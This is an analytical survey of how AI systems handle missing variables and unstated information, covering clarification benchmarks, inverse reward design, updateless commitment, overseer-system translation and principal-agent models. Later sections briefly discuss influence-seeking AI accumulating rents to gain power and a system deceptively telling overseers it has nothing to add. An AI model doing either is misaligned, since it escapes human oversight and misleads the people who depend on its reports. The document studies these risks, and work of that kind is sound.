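*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) treats a task as a *constraint satisfaction problem*. The task has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, constraints that relate the variables, some known values, and a target variable to solve for. It is *underspecified* if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. It is *1-sufficient* if learning the value of one more variable would determine the target.

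In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Let x₀ be the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, and x₁ is known to be 1. The model chooses among three options: no question is needed, ask for x₀, or ask for x₁. It should ask for x₀, because the problem already gives x₁.

If the problem also specified that the eggs came in full cartons of 12, so that x₀ = 12x₂, asking for the number of cartons, x₂, would also be correct. But the model would have to trace y back through two constraints to work this out. The hardest problems in the benchmark require more than ten such steps.

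The table shows how often four models picked a correct question when given no worked examples. The logic problems give rules about a person called Alice, and the planning problems involve stacking blocks.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
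| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The maths problems have 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning, so guessing works much better in maths. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

Li and colleagues also restored the missing values and asked the models to solve the complete problems. Success at solving correlated only modestly with success at asking. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, was 0.40 for planning, 0.30 for maths in equations, 0.24 for logic and 0.22 for maths in words. GPT-4o solved at least one complete version of each of the 1,150 logic problems, but chose a correct question for only 27.4% of them. This comparison somewhat overstates its solving ability, because the answers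 were true or false and one success was enough.

The correlation between noticing that something was missing and correctly identifying it was even weaker, at 0.09 for logic and 0.11 for planning.

### The list supplies the variable

QuestBench measures whether a model can work out which of several variables matters. It can't show whether the model would have thought of that variable, because the variable is listed among the options. Removing the options would not fix this, since the variable also appears in the equation y = x₀ − x₁. A model that picks the wrong option has still been shown the right one, so its mistake is not unawareness.

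The same formalism shows how an absent variable can make an incomplete task look complete. Suppose the antibiotic is safe if the patient's kidneys are healthy and the patient takes no interacting medicine, and the record shows only that the kidneys are healthy. The task is underspecified, and the right question is whether the patient takes an interacting medicine. But the drug system without a medicine field represents a smaller problem, in which the antibiotic is safe if the kidneys are healthy. The record is enough to solve that problem, so "no question is needed" is the correct answer within the system's own model.

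A test that mentions a factor to check whether a system is already aware of it makes the system aware of it. QuestBench's list has this problem, as did the contracts about a lawsuit.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured how much difference it can make to mention ambiguity in the prompt. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was who played Annie, which depends on the film version. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous ones.

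Su and Cardie conclude that the models knew about the ambiguity but did not show it. The word "ambiguous" may instead have prompted the models to look for a second meaning. Most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of the apparent recognition may be a tendency to agree that a problem exists. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

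### Letting the system ask anything

An open-ended test gives the model no list of questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A program playing the user had the full request, but revealed a missing item only if the model asked about that item.

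GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in at most 10.8% of the incomplete cases. The researchers then tried to make a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often. The table shows how often it asked a question first.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal made vague | Goal vague and details removed | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
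| After training on when and what to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the prompt's effect that the ability was "suppressed rather than absent". The last column weakens that conclusion, because the prompted model produced questions about as often when nothing was missing. Its questions did uncover some of the missing items, so it had some ability to select what to ask, but the prompt did not make it good at detecting when a question was needed.

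The trained model clearly distinguishes complete requests from incomplete ones. But on ambiguous questions from another dataset, it asked for clarification only 16.3% of the time, so it may have learned to recognise mainly the kinds of missing information that appeared in its training data.

Open-ended questions are also harder to score. *MIRA-Math* (2026) keeps the scoring fairly strict by using maths problems with a single correct answer. The solver asks for help in its own words, and a second language model that has the missing hints must offer one or decline.

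A system could find the missing item by luck if it went through a long checklist of questions, so a fair test would limit the number of questions or deduct points for unnecessary ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that, in software engineering, a model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer matched GPT-5's performance with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

A system that suspects an omission but doesn't know what it is can only ask something like "Is there anything else I should know?" In a clinic, that question might prompt a patient to mention their other medicines, but it is likely to score badly in these tests. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions that match a particular missing item, so it would probably deflect this one.

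### Deleting information without saying so

A test can also remove information from a task and let the system carry on. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions for a directory. The researchers ran five models in each of four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context. The agents received no replies to their questions. The last column estimates how often they would have succeeded if every agent that asked anything had received the complete information.

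| What the task leaves out | Finishes the work | Respects the constraints | Does both | Does both if questions are answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Inputs or other context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that isn't given a goal soon gets stuck, and its questions would often have helped. When a constraint is missing instead, the task still looks complete, as the drug system's smaller problem did. Agents missing a constraint finished as often as before, but they broke a rule each time they did.

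The score of zero is harsh because nobody had told the agents the rule. A new employee who doesn't know that a file is off limits might open it too. The result also doesn't show that the agents had no concept of confidential files or restricted access. They may have considered a possible restriction and judged it unlikely.

The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification, so a low rate of asking is not a property of the model alone. Averaged over all the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

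### Letting the system choose what to investigate

Testers can observe more when a system plans its own searches, because each search shows something the system took into account. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three *deep research agents*, which search the web and write long reports. To find out what people leave out of their questions, the team collected questions that three junior researchers had rewritten after an unsatisfactory answer. The team then removed similar details from existing benchmark questions.

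One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after tonsil removal. When the researchers deleted the reference to tonsil surgery, one agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs. Its score, measured against the original question, fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

On one benchmark, three agents showed no sign of noticing a problem in 74% to 93% of runs when all the removable details were gone. Wen and colleagues label any run in which the agent did not mention a problem "Unaware", but an agent might have considered a possibility such as tonsil surgery and decided not to raise it. A broad answer is also reasonable when the question is broad.

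The searches provide better evidence. Wen and colleagues checked whether each word in a search came from the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. When details were missing, more of the words usually came from none of these, which suggests that the agents were filling the gap with what they had learned in training. A search for "tonsillectomy" would have shown that the agent thought of the surgery without being prompted. The lack of such a search is weaker evidence that it did not, since an agent can consider something without searching for it.

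The share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly, so a user who checked the citations would not discover that the report had answered a different question.

### Models as implicit imputers

Statisticians often handle missing data by *multiple imputation*. They fill each gap several times with different plausible values, repeat the analysis for each version, and use the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty the gaps create. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) argues that a language model does something similar when it answers without all the relevant context. If it handles the gap properly, its answers should vary more as the context shrinks.

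To test this, van Buuren used 400 questions about short passages. GPT-4o mini answered each one ten times with the full passage, and ten times at each of several stages as the passage was cut down to nothing. He measured the spread with *entropy*,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of responses that give answer *k*. If all the responses agree, H is 0. If one answer has a share of 0.4 and three others have 0.2 each, H is about 1.33.

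On average, entropy rose as the passage shrank, as it should. But the average conceals different patterns:

| Pattern | Answers with the full passage | Answers without the passage | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Always correct | Always correct, with almost no spread | 54 (13.5%) |
| Biased | Always correct | Always wrong, with almost no spread | 41 (10.2%) |
| Uncertain | Always correct | Varied | 175 (43.8%) |
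| Other | – | – | 130 (32.5%) |

The biased pattern is the one that would mislead a user. One question was what "AFC" stands for. The passage was about American football, so the correct answer was "American Football Conference". Without the passage, the model consistently answered "Asian Football Confederation", so the spread of its answers gave no sign that the missing passage mattered.

The model probably had information about the American AFC but did not use it here, even though its answer looks like unawareness. When van Buuren asked which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50, the model answered correctly without the passage, so the words "NFL" and "Super Bowl" were evidently enough for it to use that information. It is also a little unfair to call "Asian Football Confederation" wrong when the model had no passage showing which AFC the question meant.

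The study used one small model and only ten responses per question. If the model gave an alternative answer 10% of the time, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten independent responses would contain it. Some of the apparent certainty may therefore come from the small sample.

### Listing ways to be wrong

Forecasting gives a system a reason to look for missing information without being told what is missing. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared an agent built by their company, FutureSearch, with agents based on three leading models. All the agents forecast events from late 2025 using a fixed collection of web pages. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent then read the written rationale for each forecast and ranked ten features of good forecasting by how prominent they were in it.

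Three of the features concern what a forecaster may have missed. The table shows how often each was among the top three in 1,367 rationales, along with the agent's Brier score (lower is better).

| Agent | Ways the forecast could be wrong | Other perspectives | Wildcards | Sum | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agent | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% | 61.0% | 0.119 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 15.3% | 0.130 |
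| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 0.152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.141 |

FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* adds the percentages for these features and reports that its agent's rationales focus on them 61% of the time, compared with 7% to 15% for the others. But this counts a rationale twice if two of the features are in its top three. The gap is still large after allowing for this, since the share of rationales with at least one of the features is between 37.8% and 61.0% for FutureSearch's agent and between 9.5% and 15.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

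The company's agent also used a format designed to include sections for the strongest arguments on each side. This format makes these features prominent whether or not the agent is good at finding what it has missed. Liptay and colleagues themselves call the ranking subjective.

FutureSearch acknowledges that the link to accuracy is only a correlation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest sum of the four but was more accurate than GPT-5.4. FutureSearch was also studying its own product. In a later comparison, it reports a lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8, but it left out the newest models at maximum effort because of their cost, and it does not disclose how its system works.

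A list of possible errors is useful only if it includes the ones that happen. Since the outcomes are now known, researchers could check how often the agent had listed the event that made its forecast wrong. Human experts examined 130 of the least accurate forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6 and found serious reasoning errors in 24. In many of those, the agent misjudged leaders' incentives or whether they would do what they had announced. In one, it treated a Nigerian union leader's threat of a strike as a commitment, although the same press conference had left the decision open. The agent gave the threat too much weight, which a longer list of risks might not have prevented.

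### A test for absent, unused and unobserved variables

An evaluator can combine these designs into a test that distinguishes absent, unused and merely unobserved variables. A variable is merely unobserved if the system has it in mind and lacks only its value. For software with a fixed form, an evaluator can simply read the list of fields. A language model needs an experiment with four parts, each in a fresh conversation with any memory of earlier ones switched off:

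1. *Gap.* The patient's record leaves out other medicines without saying so. The evaluator notes whether the model asks about them, searches for them or makes its advice depend on them.
2. *Value.* The record includes a list of medicines but draws no attention to it. In one version the patient takes spironolactone, and in the other a harmless medicine. The evaluator notes whether the advice changes.
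3. *Name.* The evaluator asks whether spironolactone affects the safety of the antibiotic.
4. *Explanation.* The evaluator explains the interaction and then repeats the second part.

Keeping the conversations separate matters more than the order of analysis, because it prevents the third and fourth parts from influencing the first two. The table shows the expected results.

| Condition of the variable | Gap: does the model seek it? | Value: does the advice follow it? | Name: can the model explain it? | Explanation: does the advice follow it? |
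|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merely unobserved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unused because it does not come to mind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unused even when the record states it | Either | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Absent | No | No | No | Only if the model can learn it from the explanation |

Suppose the evaluator runs each part 50 times. The model asks about other medicines in 2 runs, approves the antibiotic in 48 runs with spironolactone and 49 without, and explains the interaction correctly in all 50. The model is not using the variable, the patient's other medicines, and reminding the model to consider them might help more than teaching it about the interaction. If the model had failed to explain the interaction, that alone would not show that the variable was absent, since the model might just not know how the two drugs interact.

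Fifty runs are a reasonable minimum, because a model that asks about medicines 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of never asking in 50 runs.

The test needs controls for two kinds of false success. A model that always asks for a list of medicines would pass the first part without noticing anything about this case, so the evaluator should include patients for whom other medicines don't matter. A model might also agree that any factor the evaluator names is important. The evaluator could detect this by asking about an irrelevant factor, such as the colour of the tablet.

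Researchers with access to a model's activations can also use a probe to look for a variable without naming it to the model. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found a signal in several models that separated answerable maths and coding questions from impossible ones before the model wrote anything, although the models often answered the impossible ones anyway. A similar signal for other medicines would be evidence against that variable being absent from the model. But the result may not carry over, because the impossible questions broke a formal rule and a question that leaves out a medicine does not.

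Before relying on the test, researchers should try it on models for which they already know the correct result. They could train one small model on text with every mention of drug interactions removed, and train another to explain interactions but ignore them when giving advice. The test should classify knowledge of interactions as absent in the first model and unused in the second.

Evaluators can test only variables they have thought of, but records of past harm could suggest new ones. If an investigation found that an interaction between two drugs had injured a patient, evaluators could build the four parts around that interaction and give them to a model trained only on text that predates the discovery.

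## Objectives, commitments and oversight when something has been left out

Instructing an AI system to be careful wherever it is uncertain helps when a field on a form is blank. The instruction doesn't help the drug system that has no field for other medicines, because that system doesn't represent any uncertainty about them. A similar omission can spoil a designer's written objective, an agent's early commitment, or the communication between a system and its overseers.

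### A reward that leaves out lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward function with these terrains in mind and never thinks of lava. When the robot encounters lava, the reward function gives the lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it.

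One remedy for a stated reward that leaves something out is to treat it as evidence about the intended reward. An engineer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment she has in mind, so any other reward that would produce the same behaviour there is an equally good guess at what she wants.

A reward here is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the terrain. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals, such as the number of steps on grass, when the robot follows the stated reward in training. The robot's belief in *w* is then

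P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is its starting belief, β is how good it takes the engineer to be at designing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for rewards that score every behaviour highly.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the stated reward provides no evidence about the lava weight. If the robot starts with equal belief in lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, it ends with the same beliefs. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would be willing to cross lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible, which leads it to go around the lava. The same rule would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so they suggest that future robots ask the designer.

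### When the robot lacks the feature too

In the simplest tests, the robot had an indicator for lava, so only the engineer had overlooked it. A harder test replaced the indicator with 50 sensor readings for each patch of ground. When the robot worked from the raw readings, it avoided lava about as well as before. Lava produced unusual readings, and some of the robot's hypotheses happened to penalise them. The robot did worse when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. It then had to approximate the labels' effect with a weighted sum of readings, as well as work out how uncertain to be.

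The robot therefore needs hypotheses that give lava a different value from safe ground, though it does not need a name for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method's starting belief must include something close to the true reward. They note that the method would probably fail if the robot described terrain only by its colour.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, red must be worth 1.2, so lava scores higher than the target. This is true for every set of weights that fits the two known values, so planning for the worst case among them offers no protection against lava.

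The drug system has a similar problem. Without a medicine field, a patient who takes spironolactone has the same features as an otherwise identical patient who does not, so every reward function the system can consider gives a treatment the same value for both. Inferring the designer's intentions would not make the system more careful with the patient who takes spironolactone.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, object that methods like this are designed to identify the right hypothesis, but not to check whether the set contains it. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but the robot has no variable for distance from the table. The robot models people as choosing movements with probability proportional to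 exp(−β × cost), where a β of 0 means random behaviour and a high β means nearly perfect behaviour. If none of the robot's cost functions explains the pushes well, its estimate of β falls, which is a sign that those functions may not capture what the person wants.

A clumsy person could also produce a low β. Bobu and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, in which a robot with many hypotheses finds one that fits the pushes fairly well and treats the remaining mismatch as noise. A richer model can therefore make its own gap harder to detect. The method also needs someone to push the arm.

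In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot works out which features its teacher neglected, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a person. It then asks the teacher to choose between movements that differ in those features. In simulations, this beat a standard method by 13% on average after five questions. But the robot chooses from a list of features it already has, so the method doesn't help when the relevant feature is missing from that list.

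In *assistance games*, a system helps a person whose goals it has to infer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such systems represent their uncertainty within a set of states and actions that may itself leave things out. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games so that the list of possible goals can grow. A language model proposes new goals during a conversation, so "buy cake ingredients" can become "vanilla cake for 12" and then gain "no dairy". This allows a missing goal to be added, but either the user or the language model still has to suggest it.

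### Committing too early

A commitment can also be dangerous if the agent making it has overlooked some possibilities. An *updateless* agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, and follows it even if a later observation makes another action look better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* is about what such an agent should do if it later thinks of a possibility it hadn't considered.

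The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. The opponent will dare if it expects her to swerve when challenged, but swerve if it expects her to dare whatever happens. Alice therefore commits to daring.

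But she has overlooked "crazy" opponents, who dare whatever she does. When her opponent dares, which she had thought impossible, she realizes that such opponents might exist. A *closed-minded* Alice ignores this and keeps her commitment. An *open-minded* Alice asks what probability *p* she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start, and which policy would then have been best. Daring would have been worth −10*p* on average and swerving when challenged would have been worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 10%. She doesn't raise *p* after seeing her opponent dare, since that would give up the advantage of being updateless.

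If she settles on 20%, the results are:

| Version of Alice | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice does better on average, but a normal opponent can exploit her by daring, because it foresees that this will make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. Center on Long-Term Risk also defines a version that is open-minded except where this would allow exploitation. In this game, that version behaves like the closed-minded one and crashes into crazy opponents. No rule can always both avoid exploitation and choose the policy that is best under the revised probabilities. The Center prefers to accept some exploitation, which seems right when the alternative is a crash.

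The 20% is the weak point because the theory takes it as an input. It can't be derived from reverse Bayesianism, which only preserves ratios between old possibilities, and Alice had only one. At 5%, the open-minded Alice would dare too. If she chose the number carelessly, an opponent might be able to frighten her with a possibility that isn't real.

Besides causing crashes, closed-mindedness can leave Alice without a usable policy if she discovers a rule that makes the action she committed to impossible. She could avoid some of these difficulties by waiting until she has thought of more possibilities, but in Chicken the first driver to make a credible commitment has the advantage. The Center worries that early advanced AI systems could face the same pressure and commit before they have thought of what matters.

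### Translating between overseer and system

An overseer might catch such a mistake, but only if the overseer and the system can understand each other. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) studies translation between two speakers who divide up the world differently. In one example, the first speaker describes oil prices in steps of $10 and the second in steps of 100 yuan, assumed to be worth $15. The second speaker's "between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, a range the first speaker can't express exactly.

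They therefore use two approximations. The *inner translation* is the broadest statement in the other language that guarantees the original, here "between $80 and $100". The *outer translation* is the narrowest statement that the original guarantees, here "between $70 and $110". If the dollar speaker gives these probabilities of 50% and 70%, the probability of the original statement is between the two.

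Now suppose a pharmacist tells the drug system that has no medicine field that a patient takes spironolactone. Nothing the system can express guarantees this, so the inner translation is a contradiction. The outer translation is a tautology, such as "the patient's kidneys are healthy or they are not". The probability that the patient takes spironolactone could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, so the pharmacist's statement gives the system no information. The pharmacist can translate the system's statements exactly, such as "the patient's kidneys are healthy", and can therefore understand everything in its model and see what it lacks.

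Guerdjikova and colleagues call this *coarse awareness*, a failure to distinguish between possibilities. Under *restricted awareness*, a speaker implicitly treats a real possibility as impossible. Oil prices, for example, briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic. If only the yuan speaker allows for negative prices, no statement in the dollar speaker's language covers them, so "below 200 yuan" has no outer translation. Restricted awareness makes some of a speaker's probabilities wrong, but coarse awareness need not. The drug system's 90% forecast, for instance, can be perfectly calibrated.

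Even a true report can mislead a listener who is unaware of some possibility. Suppose two people are discussing an animal, and only one has heard of egg-laying mammals such as the platypus. If she truthfully says that the animal is a mammal, the other will conclude that it does not lay eggs, which is false if the animal is a platypus. An overseer who is unaware of a possibility that an AI system has considered could likewise draw a false conclusion from the system's true report.

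Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that consistent translations exist exactly when both languages describe parts of a single larger state space. "Consistent" means, roughly, that the inner and outer translations fit together and preserve negation as far as each speaker's awareness allows. But finding the translations requires knowing which statements in one language imply which statements in the other. The pharmacist can work this out because her language includes the system's. If the overseer and the system each lack something the other has, perhaps neither can work it out.

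### Contracts about things nobody fully understands

People often make agreements about things they only partly understand. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) distinguish a *concept*, such as "quantum computer", from the *properties* that define it. A buyer may know that some property separates quantum computers from ordinary ones without being aware of that property.

If she knows that the seller is aware of it, she can refuse to buy until he explains the difference. If she doesn't know what he is aware of, she can infer little from his silence. Unlike a buyer who is merely uncertain, she can't protect herself with a contract that cancels the sale if the computer lacks the property.

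She may still be able to use the concept instead. In one example, the buyer wants the computer only if it has property Q, and neither she nor the seller is aware of Q. Both are aware of properties P and R and of the concept "quantum computer", but the buyer is unsure how to define it. She considers three states possible:

| State | Has P? | Has Q? | Definition of "quantum computer" | Is it a quantum computer? |
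|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Has P and Q | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Has P and Q | No |
| 3 | No | No | Has none of P, Q and R | Yes |

A contract that requires a sale exactly when the computer "has P and is a quantum computer" leads to a sale only in state 1, the only state in which the computer has Q. Halpern and Piermont prove that the parties can always write a contract that captures the gains from trade if they are aware of the same things, consider only finitely many states possible, and care only about differences they can express through properties or concepts.

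The result fails if each party is unaware of something the other is aware of. In another example, one trader wants to keep her object only if it has property P, the other wants to keep his only if it has property Q, and each is unaware of the other's property. They should trade when her object lacks P and his lacks Q, but neither can propose a contract with both conditions.

Instructions to an AI system can use concepts in the same way. A designer who knows nothing about potassium could tell the drug system to approve a medicine only if "a competent pharmacist would find no dangerous interaction". But Halpern and Piermont's contracts work because there is a way to determine whether the computer is a quantum computer. Someone would also have to determine what a competent pharmacist would find, and the system cannot do that from the patient's age, kidney function and allergies.

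### Do economic models of delegation apply to AI?

Economists study delegation with *principal-agent models*, in which a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whom the principal cannot monitor perfectly. The agent may then gain *agency rents*, benefits beyond what the principal would have to pay with perfect monitoring. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this literature conflicts with the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fear that humans could lose control to influence-seeking AI systems. He took that fear to imply that AI agents would extract enormous rents.

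Carlier and Davidson reply in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI* that Christiano's scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate and later use to gain influence. They also consider accidents, in which a system harms people by doing something its designers had not foreseen. Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they "assume, rather than show" that such accidents will not happen.

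Carlier and Davidson doubt that adding unawareness to the models would help much. If economists build a model in which an employer has not thought of a harmful action that benefits the employee, the employee will unsurprisingly take it. Whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action remains an open question, and a model built on the assumption that they will cannot settle it. Economists would also have to guess which actions a superintelligent system might take.

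Hanson replied that real agency relationships contain plenty of unawareness, and that economists would have good reason to add it to their models if models without it failed to explain many real agency problems. He argued that anyone who thinks the omission matters should therefore either explain why AI is different or build better models. When one of the post's authors answered that economists found the conclusions of models with unawareness too immediate to teach much, Hanson pointed out that supply and demand is also a simple model and is still useful.

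Hanson is right that models of unawareness can be informative. They can produce results that are not obvious, such as that two parties can write a good contract about a property neither has thought of, but may be unable to write one when each has thought of a different property. Halpern and Piermont also use differences in awareness to help explain costly contract disputes, which fully aware parties could have foreseen and avoided.

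But Carlier and Davidson are right that these models don't estimate how likely designers are to miss a catastrophic action. The human record is also a weak guide to systems that are more capable than their overseers. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

Researchers still apply the framework to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on research about contracts that do not cover every circumstance. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) focuses on differences in information and goals rather than unawareness.

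### When to defer

The earlier antibiotic example shows when it is worth deferring to someone who may be more aware. There, the system without a medicine field treats everyone and earns 0.4 per patient, because one in ten comes to harm. A pharmacist who considers other medicines would earn 0.9, while one who does not would also treat everyone and earn 0.4. If a review costs 0.1 and the pharmacist considers other medicines with probability *q*, sending every patient for review earns

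0.4 + 0.5*q* − 0.1.

Deferring is therefore worthwhile if *q* is above 20%. The system could not calculate this because it cannot identify the variable it lacks. Its designers could estimate the benefit from cases where pharmacists overruled it and were right.

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist wants what is best for the patient. A more aware party with other interests may keep quiet, as the seller of the computer might. An overseer who knows that an AI system is aware of more than they are can withhold approval until it explains its reasons in terms they can check. If the overseer doesn't know this, a system that says "I have nothing to add" could be either unaware or deceptive.

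If the pharmacist has not thought of the interaction either, the review only lowers the payoff to 0.3. It may also create false confidence, because two approvals look like independent confirmation even when both reviewers have left out the same thing. A reference database that lists the interaction could still help if someone consults it. If nobody has discovered the interaction yet, the hospital can start with a few patients, record what happens to them and keep the approval rule easy to reverse.
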